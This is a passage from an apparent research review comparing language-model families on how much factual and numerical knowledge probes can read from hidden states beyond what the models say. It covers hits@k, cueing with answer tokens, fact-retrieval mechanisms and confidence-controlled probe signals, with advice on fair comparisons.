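| Llama-3-8B | 9.8% | 48.3% | 90.5% | 43% |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.2% | 57.8% | 92.1% | 41% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.2% | 23.3% | 75.3% | 39% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.9% | 46.1% | 87.1% | 39% |
| Qwen2-72B | 17.3% | 54.5% | 90.1% | 40% |

Size makes almost no difference to hits@100 within Llama 2 or Llama 3, although the larger Llama 3 model scores nearly 10 points higher at k = 5. Hits@100 is also only weakly related to accuracy. Mistral-7B gave more correct answers than any other model except Qwen2-72B, but its hits@100 was slightly lower than that of Qwen2-1.5B, which answered almost every question wrong.

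The jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3 is about 20 points. Tao and colleagues think newer training data is the likely reason. Another possible reason is vocabulary size. Llama 2 and Mistral-7B have vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, compared with about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 152,000 for Qwen2.

Reaching the top 100 should be harder with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens than with one of 32,000, but the three-character matching rule favors large vocabularies. A small vocabulary splits names into shorter tokens, which are more often too short to match. Longer tokens also have more ways to match by accident, since an eight-letter token contains six three-character strings and a three-letter token contains only one.

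The late matches fit this explanation. Tokens that far down the list are seldom good answers, so the last column roughly measures how easily a model's tokens match by accident. The figure is 27 to 31 percent for the three models with small vocabularies and 39 to 43 percent for the others. It is almost the same for Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-72B, though their accuracy differs enormously. Chance alone would produce a hits@100 of about 50 percent with the small vocabularies and 64 percent with the large ones, at the match rates these figures imply.

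Vocabulary probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Llama 3 already has a large lead at k = 5, where accidental matches are rare. Llama 2 may score lower there because the correct first token is too short to count, or Llama 3 may rank correct answers higher. On the GoodReads questions about books, late matches range from 7 to 14 percent, and the rates don't split by vocabulary.

On the book questions, Llama-3-8B surprisingly had a higher hits@100 than Llama-3-70B, which uses the same tokenizer (67.8 percent versus 44.2 percent). Most of that difference appears between k = 5 and k = 10, where the smaller model's score rises from 30.5 to 52.4 percent and the larger model's from 27.5 to 31.3 percent. A common token such as "The" could cause this increase if it often ranked sixth to tenth in the smaller model's lists. It is harder to see why knowledge of individual books would be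 concentrated at those ranks.

The "unsure" option also affected the families differently. The SkipUnsure filter raised accuracy on popular DBpedia subjects from 3.9 to 9.3 percent for Qwen2-7B, but only from 16.5 to 16.7 percent for Mistral-7B. Much of the difference in their original accuracy therefore came from how readily each model declined to answer.

### How much the hidden states add to the output

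The families also differ in hidden knowledge, measured as a probe's advantage over the best output baseline. Gekhman and colleagues report an average advantage of 57 percent for Gemma-2-9B and 14 percent for Llama-3-8B. Their average across all three models is 40 percent, which implies about 49 percent for the third, Mistral-7B.

These percentages are relative to the baseline, so a small one can result from a good baseline instead of uninformative hidden states. Suppose that probes on two models both rank 80 percent of answer pairs correctly. If the best baseline ranks 70 percent correctly for one model and 51 percent for the other, the gaps are 14 and 57 percent.

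A strong baseline helps explain Llama's small gap. Its probe had a much smaller lead over P(True), the model's own judgment of a proposed answer, than over the two baselines that use the probability of generating the answer. Llama often fails to produce answers that it can recognize as correct, but much of that recognition shows up in its output when it is prompted to judge them.

A large gap also doesn't mean that a probe will recover many answers. The table compares the gaps with the models' accuracy when the probe had to choose one answer from 1,000 samples:

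| Model | Probe's relative advantage | Greedy decoding | Probe's choice | Probe's choice, with the correct answer added if missing | Perfect choice from the samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14% | 22.1% | 25.4% | 34.5% | 44.2% |
| Mistral-7B | about 49% | 18.8% | 22.0% | 33.9% | 38.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57% | 22.7% | 23.7% | 27.6% | 49.8% |

Gemma had the largest gap and the most questions with at least one correct sampled answer, but its probe gained only 1 point over greedy decoding, compared with 3.3 points for Llama's. One reason may be that Gemma's samples contained more wrong answers for the probe to reject. A random sample from Gemma was right half as often as its greedy answer, while one from Llama was right about three-quarters as often.

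The comparison has other weaknesses. The prompt for Llama and Mistral told them to try their best but to answer "None" if they had to. It didn't work well enough with Gemma, so Gekhman and colleagues gave Gemma a different one. They also tested each model on answers it had generated itself, so the three probes had to reject different wrong answers.

### Where the families agree

The families look much more alike when researchers supply the first token of the correct answer. These are the shares of errors that Sok and colleagues corrected in this way, on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens:

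| Approximate size | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 32.7% (1B) | 44.2% (1B) | 40.5% (1.5B) |
| 3 to 4 billion | 41.4% (4B) | 48.6% (3B) | 42.4% (3B) |
| 7 to 12 billion | 43.3% (12B) | 46.3% (8B) | 43.5% (7B) |
| Largest model | 44.6% (27B) | 46.7% (70B) | 44.5% (72B) |

Only three of the 16 models are less than 40 percent accurate: Gemma-3 1B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (31.9 percent) and Gemma-3 270M (21.6 percent). Llama is the most accurate family at every size, but it leads the next family by only 2 to 6 percentage points.

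Differences in tokenizers don't seem to explain Llama's small lead in English. The first token of an answer averages 3.8 characters for Gemma, 3.2 for Llama and 3.1 for Qwen. Gemma therefore had the longest cues, but it didn't recover the most answers.

In other languages, the tokenizer may matter much more. Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B had similar accuracies in Korean before the cue, at 12.9 and 14.2 percent. The cue added 18.8 points for Llama and 7.3 for Qwen. The first token of a Korean answer is a single character 65 percent of the time with Llama's tokenizer and 94 percent of the time with Qwen's, so Llama's cues tended to reveal more of the answer. Llama's larger gain therefore may not mean that it had stored many more facts in Korean.

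### Where models retrieve facts

Some of the variation could come from how the models work internally. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models to see whether facts enter the hidden states through attention steps or feedforward steps. The models included GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and several DeepSeek models, which are Llama or Qwen models that the company DeepSeek trained further.

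In their main experiment, the researchers blocked one kind of step at the last token of the subject's name in five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's 50 highest-ranked tokens were close in meaning to words that Wikipedia associates with the subject. If the count dropped sharply, the blocked steps had probably been supplying information about the subject.

In most GPT models, the count dropped sharply when the researchers blocked early feedforward steps. In most Qwen models, blocking early attention had a large effect. Models within the same family sometimes differed, however. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B behaved like the GPT models, while Llama-3.2-3B depended on early attention. Among the DeepSeek models built from Qwen, the 14-billion-parameter model depended on both kinds of step, and the 7-billion-parameter one gave inconsistent results.

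A second experiment found less difference between families. Choe and colleagues added noise to the subject's name, which made the model less likely to give the right answer, and then restored the clean hidden state at one layer. They measured how much of the benefit disappeared if selected attention or feedforward steps kept their noisy output:

| Model | Benefit lost with noisy attention | Benefit lost with noisy feedforward steps |
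|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |

By this test, Qwen depends on feedforward steps about as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues put more trust in the first experiment, because information can bypass a disrupted attention step. That is plausible, but the first experiment counts words related to the subject instead of correct answers, so the two experiments may measure different things.

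The researchers also looked for a feature of the models' design that would explain the difference, but found none. The pattern was the same for subjects with one-token names, and neither the number of attention heads nor the size of the feedforward layers explained it. Vocabulary size didn't explain it either, since Llama-3.2-1B has a vocabulary closer in size to Qwen's than to GPT-2 XL's but behaved like GPT-2 XL.

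If model families retrieve facts in different places, a probe that reads the same layer and token in every model could miss facts in some families that it would find in others. However, this study included only facts that the models recalled correctly, and facts that a model ranks second or third may be retrieved differently.

### What remains after controlling for confidence

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured how much a linear probe can learn from a model's hidden states beyond what the model's output confidence reveals. The probe predicted how low a probability the model would give to each actual next token in Wikipedia text, which is a different task from factual recall.

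Confident models are usually less surprised, so a probe could do well just by detecting confidence. Carmichael therefore removed the part of the correlation that the probability of the top-ranked token and the length of the hidden-state vector could explain. In the smallest GPT-2 model, this reduced the correlation from 0.51 to 0.29. Across 14 models from six families, the controls removed 60.3 percent of the probe's signal on average, and between 44 and 76 percent in individual models. These are some of the correlations that remained:

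| Approximate size | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.286 (1B) | 0.275 (1.5B) | 0.216 (1B) | – |
| 3 to 4 billion | 0.091 (3B) | 0.263 (3B) | 0.191 (4B) | – |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.093 (8B) | 0.255 (7B) | – | 0.313 (7B) |

Carmichael treats scores below 0.15 as too weak to count, because random and poorly trained probes can score nearly that high. The two larger Llama models fall below this level, while the smallest has one of the best scores in the table. Qwen models score between 0.21 and 0.28 across sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

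As in the study by Gekhman and colleagues, hidden states added much less to the output of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model than to that of Mistral-7B. But the result for Llama-3.2-1B suggests that this isn't a property of the whole Llama family. The remaining signal also doesn't follow the retrieval pattern that Choe and colleagues found, since Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B both depended on early feedforward steps.

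The best evidence on what causes the differences comes from Pythia, a set of models that EleutherAI trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Two of the eight sizes, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, have 24 layers and 16 attention heads. Their remaining correlations were 0.105 and 0.106, while the other six sizes scored between 0.21 and 0.38. A second 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on text with duplicates removed, scored 0.100. Size alone doesn't explain the low scores, because the 1-billion-parameter model falls between the two in size and scored 0.246.

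The 1.4-billion-parameter model's signal became weak only later in training. Its remaining correlation was 0.314 early on, then fell even as the model got better at predicting text. More flexible probes didn't restore the signal to the range of the other models. The model's design therefore seems to affect whether training preserves the information in a form that probes can read. But no other Pythia model has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't show which of the two matters.

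The training recipe matters as well. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same number of layers, number of attention heads and hidden-state size, but Mistral's remaining correlation is more than three times Llama's.

This signal is somewhat useful for question answering. When Carmichael set a probe trained only on Wikipedia text to flag 20 percent of cases, it caught about one in eight of the confident errors that output confidence had missed. But flagging an error doesn't identify the right answer, and a model family with a weak signal here could still encode correct answers that another kind of probe can read.

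### Comparing numbers

A study of arithmetic compares written answers and probes in several families at once. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They gave the models one worked example before asking for a written answer. They also trained a linear probe to pick the larger number from the hidden state at the end of the question:

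| Model | Written answer | Probe | Written answer after training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |

Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B did no better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, because they almost always chose the second number. Yet their probes were among the most accurate, and ordinary training on the task raised their written accuracy to around 95 percent. Before this training, written accuracy differed by 20 points across the five models and probe accuracy by about 5, so the families differed mainly in how well they used the information in their hidden states when answering.

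When comparing numbers, as with the logic questions, the model doesn't have to recall a fact because the prompt contains everything it needs, and the probe only has to choose between two options. The results are therefore weak evidence about how many birthplaces or capitals a probe could recover, but they show that a model family can give poor answers for reasons unrelated to its hidden states.

### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

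Researchers should compare models of similar size from each family, and do so at several sizes. On Carmichael's measure, Llama and Qwen are almost equal at 1 billion parameters but differ nearly threefold at 3 billion.

The models should also match in instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Yuchi and colleagues compared an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with the original Mistral-7B, which has not had this training. An instruction-tuned model may be better at following a question's format without having stored more facts.

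Prompts are harder to match across models, because using the same prompt for all of them can put one family at a disadvantage, as the "unsure" option did with Qwen2-7B. Using different prompts makes it unclear whether the model or the wording caused a difference. Averaging over several prompts chosen in advance, as for hits@k, would reduce both problems.

Ranking complete answers from a fixed list removes the effects of tokenization from hits@k, but its effects on cueing are harder to remove. Giving each model the same first letter may not be a fair comparison, because a model might not normally begin the answer with a single-letter token. When Sok and colleagues inserted the correct first character as a separate token, Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points, and in one case its answer changed from George Carlin to Gore Vidal. Restricting the model to tokens that began with the correct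 character avoided this problem and raised accuracy by 10.5 points.

The amount of training data a probe needs depends partly on the size of the model's hidden states. Carmichael found that the signal in Qwen 2.5 0.5B looked almost absent until the probe had around 500 training examples for each number in the hidden state. Repeated runs with too little data gave nearly identical low scores, so consistent results didn't mean that the probe had enough examples.

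The hardest thing to match across model families is which facts appeared in their training text, and how often. Most developers don't publish this text, so when a model fails on a fact, researchers usually can't check whether the fact was there. Training every design from scratch on the same text, as with Pythia, solves this problem but is very expensive for large models. A cheaper option is to train existing models further on the same biographies of invented people. Some models would still learn the biographies faster than others, so researchers should compare them at points where they rank the correct answer first equally often.
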